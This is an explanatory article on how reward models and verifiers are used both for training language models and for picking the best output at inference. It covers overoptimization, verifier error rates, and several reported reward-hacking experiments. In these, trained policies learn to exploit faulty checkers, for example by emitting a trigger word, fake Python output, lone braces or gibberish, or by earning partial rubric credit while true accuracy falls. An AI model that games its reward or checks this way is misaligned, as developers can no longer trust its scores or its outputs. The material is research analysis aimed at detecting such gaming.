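# Using a Training Reward Model to Choose Outputs at Inference: Reranking, Guided Search and Overoptimization

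## Reward models and the two ways of using them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a candidate output and returns a score as a proxy for the output's quality. AI developers mostly build reward models to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores derive from human judgments, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After training, the same reward model can also score several answers to a user's question so that the system returns only the highest-scoring one.

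The language model that generates the outputs is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The *reference policy* is the same model before a given round of optimization.

Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness, and paying people to check every answer is too expensive. The usual solution is to train a model to predict human preferences and optimize its predictions instead, as OpenAI describes in a post on Goodhart's law (the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target). The score that the system optimizes is the *proxy reward*, and the quality it should track is the *true reward*. Both tend to rise at first, but then the true reward tends to fall as the proxy reward keeps rising, which is called *overoptimization* or reward hacking.

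Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an early example from Anthropic, where researchers split a set of human preferences in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from that reward model stopped carrying over to the held-out one. Because both reward models were fitted to data from the same pool, they probably shared some errors, so this kind of test may well detect overoptimization late.

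### From preferences to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset of human feedback. Two language models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the second answer, and the reward model has only that preference to learn from, because nobody scored either answer.

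The standard bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assigns each output a hidden score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

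To fit the scores, developers take a language model, add a small output layer that returns a single number at the end of the answer, and train the whole model to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs. The loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher than the chosen one, and it shrinks toward zero as the chosen answer's lead grows. Lambert notes that most developers make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

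As Liu and colleagues point out, the preference data determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Because each comparison involves two answers to the same prompt, adding 5 to all scores on one prompt and subtracting 2 from all scores on another would fit the data equally well. A score of 3.1 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer may also be wrong, because judges pick the better of the answers they are shown, and sometimes all of those answers are wrong.

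### Scoring for correctness

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace preference labels with correctness labels. An *outcome reward model* predicts whether a finished answer is correct. Each training example is a single solution marked 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, rather than a comparison between answers. In the common design, the model estimates at every token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the solution will end in the right answer, and the developer combines these probabilities into one score by taking their mean, minimum or product. Because the label depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is labeled correct at every token.

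A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning. Its training labels mark steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, which takes far more annotation, but the model can identify the step where the reasoning goes wrong. It also scores steps before the solution is complete, so a system can use it for guided search, dropping low-scoring partial solutions along the way.

Programmatic checkers involve no learning. They compare the final answer with a stored one, or run submitted code against tests. A large part of their appeal is that fluent prose has no effect on them. But in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that a proof has no final number to compare. They report that language models trained on final-answer rewards still frequently write invalid proofs and often judge other invalid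 proofs to be valid.

Simple matching rules can also reject a correct answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) therefore combined a rule-based mathematics verifier with a small language model as a second check. A verifier is anything, learned or programmed, that judges whether an output is correct. The study also tested several learned verifiers on answers that the rules had not accepted. One of them, general-verifier, averaged a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86 across four datasets, meaning that about one in ten of the answers it accepted was wrong and it rejected about one in seven correct answers.

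### One prompt, followed through both uses

Suppose a developer has a finished reward model and puts the South African question to work.

In training, the question is one of many in a prompt set. The current policy writes, say, eight answers, and the reward model scores each. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then nudges the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that answers like the high scorers become more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the policy can drift a long way from where it started and, as Liu and colleagues warn, exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty*:

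reward used in training = r(x, y) − λ · [log π(y given x) − log π_ref(y given x)]

Here π is the probability that the current policy gives to output y on prompt x, and π_ref is the probability under the reference policy. The average of the bracket over the current policy's own outputs is the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures in nats how far the current policy has moved from the reference. The setting λ is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat. An output that is twenty times as likely under the current policy as under the reference policy loses about 3λ, since the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. The penalty is largest for outputs that the reference policy would almost never produce, and the reward model usually has little data on those outputs.

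This process repeats for each batch of prompts. When the run ends, the developer releases the policy's weights and sets the reward model aside. A user who asks about South Africa six months later gets an answer from the policy alone, without the reward model scoring it.

Reranking leaves the policy's weights unchanged. For each question, the policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the developer pays to generate sixteen answers for every one delivered. This technique is usually called *best-of-N*. OpenAI also calls it "rejection sampling", while Lambert keeps that term for a training method in which the developer samples and scores answers in the same way and then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers.

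The answers that users see still shift, because high-scoring answers make up a larger share of returned answers than of sampled ones. KL divergence measures this shift too, and it grows only with the logarithm of N. Using reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need around 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

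### What differs between the uses

| | Training | Reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts scored | A set that the developer chose in advance | Whatever users send |
| Outputs scored | Samples from a policy that keeps changing | N samples from a fixed policy |
| Stored answers or tests | Often available | Usually missing |
| What the scores do | Many scores together shift the weights | One comparison picks one answer |
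| Reach of an error | Potentially every later answer | The answer at hand |

A developer who trains on mathematics problems with known solutions can score every output with a programmatic checker and never fit a reward model. Users' questions don't come with known solutions, so choosing among outputs at inference often requires a learned scorer, regardless of what supplied the training signal.

Reward model errors also have different effects in training and at inference. Suppose a reward model overrates one output in a hundred by enough to rank it above any good answer. In training, those outputs are 1% of what the policy learns from. If they have nothing in common, the updates they cause point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. But if they share a trait, such as great length, training can build it into the weights, where it affects every user until someone retrains the model.

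Reranking does not average out the scorer's errors. If the scorer overrates 1% of outputs enough to rank them above all correctly scored ones, the chance that the pool contains an overrated output is about 4% with N = 4 and 63% with N = 100. The system returns an overrated output whenever the pool contains one, so with N = 100 it gives a bad answer more often than not. A bad answer does not affect the next question, which gets a fresh draw, and the developer can replace the scorer without changing the policy.

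A reward used in training is therefore a tool for producing behaviour. The developer cares about the resulting policy, so a crude score is good enough if it pushes the policy the right way. When a system maximizes the reward at inference, the reward is its goal, and errors in the score lead directly to bad choices. A reward model that worked in training may therefore not work for choosing outputs, though people often assume that a signal good enough for the first is good enough for the second. OpenAI's 60,000 samples are already evidence against another common assumption, that selection always optimizes the reward harder than training does.

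### Who selects with a learned scorer now

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. With compute equivalent to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model, Claude reached 84.8%, and accuracy kept rising beyond the limits of majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Anthropic did not offer the method in the model it deployed at the time.

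Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, from May 2025, describes a similar procedure for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The system samples several attempts in parallel and discards any that break the tests visible in the code repository. An internal scoring model then chooses from the remaining attempts. This raised Claude Opus 4's score from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.7% to 80.2%. In September 2025 Anthropic applied the same steps to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score rose from 77.2% to 82.0%. The scoring model's share of these gains is unclear because the figures combine its effect with that of the test filter. Anthropic also does not say in the announcements whether the scoring model had ever been used as a training reward.

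At the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, Shao and colleagues trained a proof-writing model on nearly the same standard that it maximizes at test time. They trained a verifier to write out the flaws it finds in a proof and then grade the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Those grades became the reward for the proof writer, which also earned reward for grading its own proofs as the verifier would. At test time the proof writer both writes and grades. It starts with 64 proofs, analyses each one 64 times, and rewrites the proofs with the best average grades to address the flaws it found. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Human experts marked the top-scoring proofs and credited the system with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90.

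It is harder to tell whether commercial products use a learned scorer. Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-N. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel compute at test time, and OpenAI's current developer guide lists a pro option for its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* presents a special mode for hard problems in science and engineering. None of these labels implies a learned scorer. Parallel compute can also mean taking a majority vote or having a model read all the drafts and write a new answer from them.

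## What a reward signal needs in order to train a model

A reward can score many answers wrongly and still train a good model. Training depends on differences between scores, so the reward has to give different scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, with better answers scoring higher on average. Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure instead how often the reward model ranks two answers in the right order.

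### Accuracy and reward variance

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, correctly ranking them from worst to best. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes PPO, push each answer's probability up or down in proportion to the gap between its score and the average. The best answer is only 0.015 above average, so it gets a small push. Another reward model scores the same answers 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. It ranks the middle two in the wrong order, but it puts the best answer 0.4 above average, which makes the push about 27 times as large.

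Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this difference into a theory. They define accuracy as the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. They define reward variance, for a prompt x and a given policy, as

Var = average of [r(x, y) − m]²

where y runs over outputs sampled from the policy and m is their mean score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Variance depends on the gaps between them, and only for outputs that this particular policy tends to produce.

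Their main theorem concerns the time that training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. That time is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the average running over the training prompts and the variance measured on the policy before training. The bound applies to the proxy reward and the true reward alike. In the example above, the accurate reward model has about 680 times less variance, so its minimum training time is about nine times as long. Earlier work had already shown that low variance makes the gradient small. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training gets going, and the new proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives shrink as well. The bound is only a speed limit, though: high variance doesn't guarantee fast training, or training in the right direction.

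A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly but still trains the policy quickly, because it scores one good output far above all the others. For this second result, they assume a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each possible output, unlike real language models, which share their weights across outputs.

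### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with seven different rewards. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. They fitted five weaker reward models to its preferences, varying how many of the training comparisons used the policy's own outputs. They also made a copy of the true reward that kept every ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing variances, because multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred.

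| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

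The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the 66%-accurate model did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward model beat training on the true reward. The public-dataset column looks like a poor guide for choosing a training reward, since the learned model that did best there had the lowest variance of the five and the lowest accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

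After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because the comparison covered only seven rewards and one was built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

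Accuracy matters more as training goes on. In longer runs, gains from the learned reward models level off sooner than gains from the true reward, and they can reverse as the policy starts to exploit errors. A separate experiment with four public reward models shows the same danger. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't follow. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another, so a single leaderboard can't settle which one a developer should train with. (Best-of-N is different in this respect, since a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, however small its gaps.)

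### Pass/fail rewards with random errors

Many verifiers return only pass or fail. If a fraction q of the policy's answers passes, the reward variance is q(1 − q), which is zero when all answers pass or all fail. A problem that the policy always gets wrong therefore provides no training signal, even with a perfect verifier.

When some answers pass and some fail, training still has to move the model in the right direction. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out when this happens under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards.

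Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. The verifier accepts a share TPR of correct answers (its true positive rate) and a share FPR of wrong ones (its false positive rate). The difference is called J:

J = TPR − FPR

A correct answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. Subtracting the group mean lowers both by the same amount, so the gap is still J, and dividing by σ makes it J/σ. The policy-gradient update then lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) · J/σ. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in another factor of p(1 − p), which gives

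dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. At J = 0 it stays put, and below zero it grows until wrong answers take over. Noise changes the speed of training and leaves the destination alone: at J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would with a perfect verifier.

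A policy can improve even when trained with some very bad verifiers. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the policy is right 20% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 18 correct ones and 48 wrong ones. Almost three-quarters of the rewards go to wrong answers, so an accepted answer picked at random would usually be wrong. The policy still improves because J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is positive, at 0.3.

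The derivation assumes that the verifier's errors are random, meaning that its chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. It also omits the KL penalty. With the penalty, the policy settles where reward is balanced against staying close to the reference policy. A noisier verifier leaves the final policy closer to the reference, so even random errors change the result of training.

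Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping test verdicts. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on its first attempt.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
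| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. It is still a prediction that the noisy runs would reach the same end point as the others, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when they were still behind.

In the two rows with J = 0.3, rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. The σ in the formula may explain why. For a policy that is wrong 87% of the time, σ is about 0.19 under the strict verifier and 0.44 under the lenient one, so at the start of training the same J pushes more than twice as hard under the strict verifier.

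Other experiments with random errors are mostly consistent with this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. The formula predicts only slower learning in that case, so the result also depends on something about the model that J doesn't capture.

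### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers tend to fail on particular kinds of output, and a policy can learn to produce those kinds more often. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training small models to add and subtract decimals, with specific faults introduced into an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker had no faults, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

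Faults that made the checker reject correct answers mostly just delayed training. In an extreme case, where the checker rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Faults that accepted wrong answers were much worse. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the clean checker. When the checker passed any output containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word but kept mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its final accuracy was 0.6%.

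The "python" collapse happened even though J never fell below zero. The faulty checker still accepted every correct answer, so TPR stayed at 100% and J could not become negative. In the formula, training can directly make correct answers more likely, but a language model learns ways of writing. At the start, an ordinary attempt earned the reward about one time in five, while an output containing Python code always earned it. Training therefore reinforced the code at the expense of the arithmetic.

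Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. The outcome depended mainly on how common the phrase was at the start and whether outputs containing it were more or less likely than average to be correct. Common phrases caused collapse if they were associated with wrong answers and a plateau if they were associated with correct ones. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually faded out before doing damage.

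A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start can train a worse model. One faulty verifier accepted any answer within a set distance of the correct one, and training plateaued. The researchers then halved the accepted range, keeping only the part above the correct value or only the part below it. This verifier initially made fewer errors but trained worse models, probably because it taught them to overshoot or undershoot. Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to fix most plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on every other step.

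### Real verifiers: two cases of tolerance

Errors deliberately built into a checker may be unusually easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses, then trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extended tests, using the same 250 problems and the same compute.

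After 400 steps, the models trained on the leaky tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower on held-out problems than the other group. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set beforehand. Their training reward was 8.37 points higher, however, so a developer judging progress by the reward would have overestimated it.

Zhang could also predict where the unearned reward would go. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewards that later went to such programs. On problems the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A review of all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that failed the extra tests found that about 48% were wrong. Most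 of the others failed for different reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

The share of false positives didn't grow during training. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones. When a correct and an incorrect program both pass, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy toward the incorrect one. The results held up in two other model families, but all of the models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and even the run extended to 800 steps was short.

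Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate a weaker verifier in a setting without tests. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. A language model judged each answer against a rubric of weighted criteria, and three frontier models graded the trained policies. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the verifier scored on average within about one point out of 100 of those trained with the best verifier tested. Grading with Gemma cost about 1% as much as grading with the frontier models.

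Agreement with the frontier models was a weak guide to training results. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score (F1, which combines precision and recall) of 0.76 and was among the best training verifiers. Qwen3 8B had almost the same score, but training on its verdicts left the 8B policy worse than it started. LFM2 24B, a very weak verifier with a score of 0.54, slightly improved the 8B policy but badly damaged a 1.7B one. So "good enough" describes particular verifiers that worked, and Plesner and colleagues picked out Gemma after seeing the training results. They also did not test specifically whether the policies exploited the verifier.

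### Real verifiers: two cases of collapse

Their runs lasted about 100 steps, which may be too short for the worst problems to appear. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a 7B Qwen model on medical questions for longer, with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric verifier. The policy's score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward kept rising. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still improving at the end. Steps aren't the same size in the two studies, but a run that stopped at step 100 would not have shown the decline.

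At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the policy had just begun to earn credit for. Under the weak verifier, a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. Under the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

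The false positives probably grew here and not in Zhang's experiment because the policy could learn a habit that produced them. An answer that mentions half of what a criterion requires can pass the verifier on thousands of different prompts, whereas a wrong program that passes three tests usually does so on only one problem.

A better verifier can't fix a bad rubric, either. Frontier models that graded without the rubric preferred the original model even to the one trained with the strong verifier. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

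*From Accuracy to Robustness* reports a more abrupt collapse. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5B verifier for mathematics, raising its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then trained a policy using the verifier as a second check after the rule-based one. After about 450 iterations, the training reward jumped while correctness as judged by GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepted as correct, such as a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish.

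Before fine-tuning, the same verifier was less accurate but trained a better policy, which averaged 57.3% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% for the best checkpoint of the collapsed run. However, empty symbols fooled this verifier 23.6% of the time in a separate test, and the researchers suspect that the policy was too weak to find the trick. xVerify, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, was much more robust, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

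### Learning from random rewards

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which can improve even when trained on rewards that contain no information. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

In the best-known case, the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. J is zero for such a reward, so the formula predicts no systematic change. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held after the model's release.

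*Spurious Rewards* attributes this effect to clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how far one update can change an output's probability. On this account, clipping favours what the model is already likely to write, and Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in code, which works well for it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead points to contamination: the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly attributes the effect to shortcuts that retrieve memorized answers.

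Contamination can't easily explain all the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains on models outside the Qwen family, using training data that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. It finds the bias from clipping too small to provide a learning signal, and argues that clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on prompts that gave an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens without the instruction had a very different result, so the instruction seems to have drawn out an ability the model already had, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

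Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but a rising benchmark score doesn't show that the reward model was any good. Gupta and Joshi recommend also reporting a run with random rewards for comparison.

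## What a reward signal needs in order to pick the best output

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score, however small its lead. The two reward models in the earlier four-answer example differed greatly as training signals because one spread its scores much more widely. But reranking those four answers with either model selects the same one, because both models score it highest.

### Order within one prompt, especially at the top

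Any change to the scores that preserves their order also preserves the choice. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, whatever its reward variance. Such a model ranks the policy's N answers exactly as the true reward does, so the system returns the best one. No other reward model can do better with the same answers, and since this holds for every set of N answers, it also holds on average. The compressed copy of the true reward in their Pythia experiment trained the policy slowly, but it would select answers exactly as well as the true reward.

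The same paper describes a reward model that is almost entirely wrong but trains a policy quickly because it scores one good output far above the rest. That model can be poor at choosing outputs at inference. Suppose it ranks the remaining outputs in reverse, and the policy writes the good one once in 1,000 attempts. With N = 10, the pool contains the good output about 1% of the time, and otherwise the system returns the worst of the 10. The developer would need N = 3,000 to have the good output in the pool 95% of the time.

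Real reward models fall between these extremes, and their average accuracy over pairs of outputs may not reveal errors among the highest scores. For example, a prompt might have 100 equally likely answers, all of different quality. Reward model A ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst answer first. Reward model B ranks the best 85 correctly and reverses the order of the worst 15. Both get about 98% of pairs right. With N = 100 samples, A returns the worst answer 63% of the time, while B's errors almost never affect the result because the samples almost always include one of the best 85 answers.

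Accuracy averaged over many prompts can also overstate how well a scorer chooses between outputs for the same prompt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a language model that scores patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. A random correct patch outscored a random wrong one 79% of the time across all issues, but 75% of the time when both patches were for the same issue. The scorer tended to give higher scores on easier issues, which raises the pooled figure but doesn't help choose between two patches for one issue.

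### The ceiling with a pass/fail verifier

With a pass/fail verifier, the system has to pick at random among the accepted candidates. Let p be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are correct (in the training formula above, p was the share of wrong answers). The verifier accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. Then

a = tp

is the probability that an answer is both correct and accepted, and

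s = a + f(1 − p)

is the probability that the verifier accepts it at all. If the N candidates are independent, the verifier rejects all of them with probability (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. Counting an empty-handed system as a failure, as Iyengar does, the probability of returning a correct answer is

(a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^N]

A larger N brings the bracket closer to 1 and has no effect on a/s. That ratio is the ceiling.

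Suppose a weak verifier accepts 60% of correct answers (t = 0.6) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4). If the policy gets a prompt right half the time, the verifier accepts 30 correct and 20 wrong answers out of every 100, so the ceiling on accuracy is 60%. If the policy gets a prompt right 10% of the time, the verifier accepts 6 correct and 36 wrong answers, and the ceiling is about 14%. With N = 16 on the harder prompt, the pool contains a correct answer 81% of the time, but the system returns one only about 14% of the time.

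Selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t/f, which is 1.5 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 6.

Because the ceiling depends on p, a developer has to calculate it for each prompt before averaging. If the policy gets half of the prompts right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average accuracy is 50%. The ceilings for the two halves are 93% and 14%, which average to 54%. Putting the average accuracy into the formula would give 60%.

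*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) evaluates code generation with artificial verifiers that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. Even if these verifiers accept every correct program, their ceilings on a problem with p = 0.1 are 13%, 18% and 31%. To reach a ceiling of 90%, a verifier would have to reject almost 99% of wrong programs.

At small N, a verifier can also make results worse by rejecting correct answers. Iyengar found that with one attempt per issue on SWE-bench Verified, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had no other patch to submit when it discarded a correct one.

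### Why the same verifier can train a model to full accuracy

The idealized training model of Rad and colleagues predicts that training with this weak verifier will eventually bring the policy to full accuracy, because the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones (t > f). When the same verifier is used only to select outputs, accuracy is capped at 14% or 60%. Both results are correct under their own assumptions.

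In the training model, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.6 and wrong answers 0.4. A single verdict is weak evidence about an answer, but training pools many verdicts. After 100 verdicts on correct answers and 100 on wrong ones, the expected gap of 0.2 is almost three times its standard error. Each round of training also starts from the policy that the previous round improved. Suppose, as a simplification, that the developer trains the policy to reproduce the distribution of its accepted answers, then samples again and repeats. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, so a policy that starts at 10% correct passes 99% after 17 rounds. Reranking amounts to the first round only, and it relies on a single verdict for each candidate.

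The later rounds help only if the verifier's errors are random, so that a wrong answer which passed once may well fail the next time. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that if the verifier always gives the same output the same verdict, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to accepted outputs as the KL penalty shrinks toward zero. This restricted policy has accuracy a/s, which is also the ceiling for selection. After the first round, every answer the policy writes passes, including the wrong ones, so the reward gives no further reason to prefer the correct ones and training loses its advantage over selection.

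Consistent verdicts on individual outputs are an extreme case, but errors that recur on the same kind of output have a similar effect. One of the faulty checkers that Egashira and colleagues built accepted answers close to the correct number. By about step 50 of training, it was accepting nearly all of the policy's wrong answers, so almost every answer earned the same reward and learning stalled. Gupta and Joshi also find in their survey that plateaus and collapses come from false positives the policy can exploit, while systematic errors it can't trigger cause gradual or limited damage.

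When a reward signal has exploitable errors, selection can work better than training. Training with the checker that accepted any output containing the word "python" ended in collapse. The untrained policy was right about 20% of the time. If, say, 1% of its wrong answers contained the word, reranking with the same checker could reach at most 96% accuracy, because the policy stays fixed and still rarely writes the word.

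### Asking the verifier again

If errors were random, reranking could also pool verdicts by calling the verifier several times on each candidate and taking a majority vote. Nine independent calls would raise the weak verifier's true positive rate from 60% to 73% and lower its false positive rate from 40% to 27%. The ceiling on the harder prompt would rise from 14% to 23%, and with 101 calls it would reach about 84%.

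Actual judges tend to repeat their mistakes. Iyengar shows that extra calls lower the ceiling whenever they increase acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of correct ones. To see how often this happens, Iyengar used existing verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, treating each call as going to a randomly chosen judge.

| Nine calls compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
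|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average ceiling across problems | 71.7% to 71.8% | 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Change in correct answers returned, N = 64 | About zero | +4.8 points |

For a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges marked the answer correct, so a majority vote mostly confirmed the error. Using nine judge calls per candidate lowered the ceiling for 61% of the problems. On GPQA, the judges' disagreements were more useful, and nine calls raised the ceiling for 86% of the problems. But even there, using nine calls on every candidate was never the best option when Iyengar counted a judge call and a generated answer equally against the budget.

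### Graded scores and the start of the ROC curve

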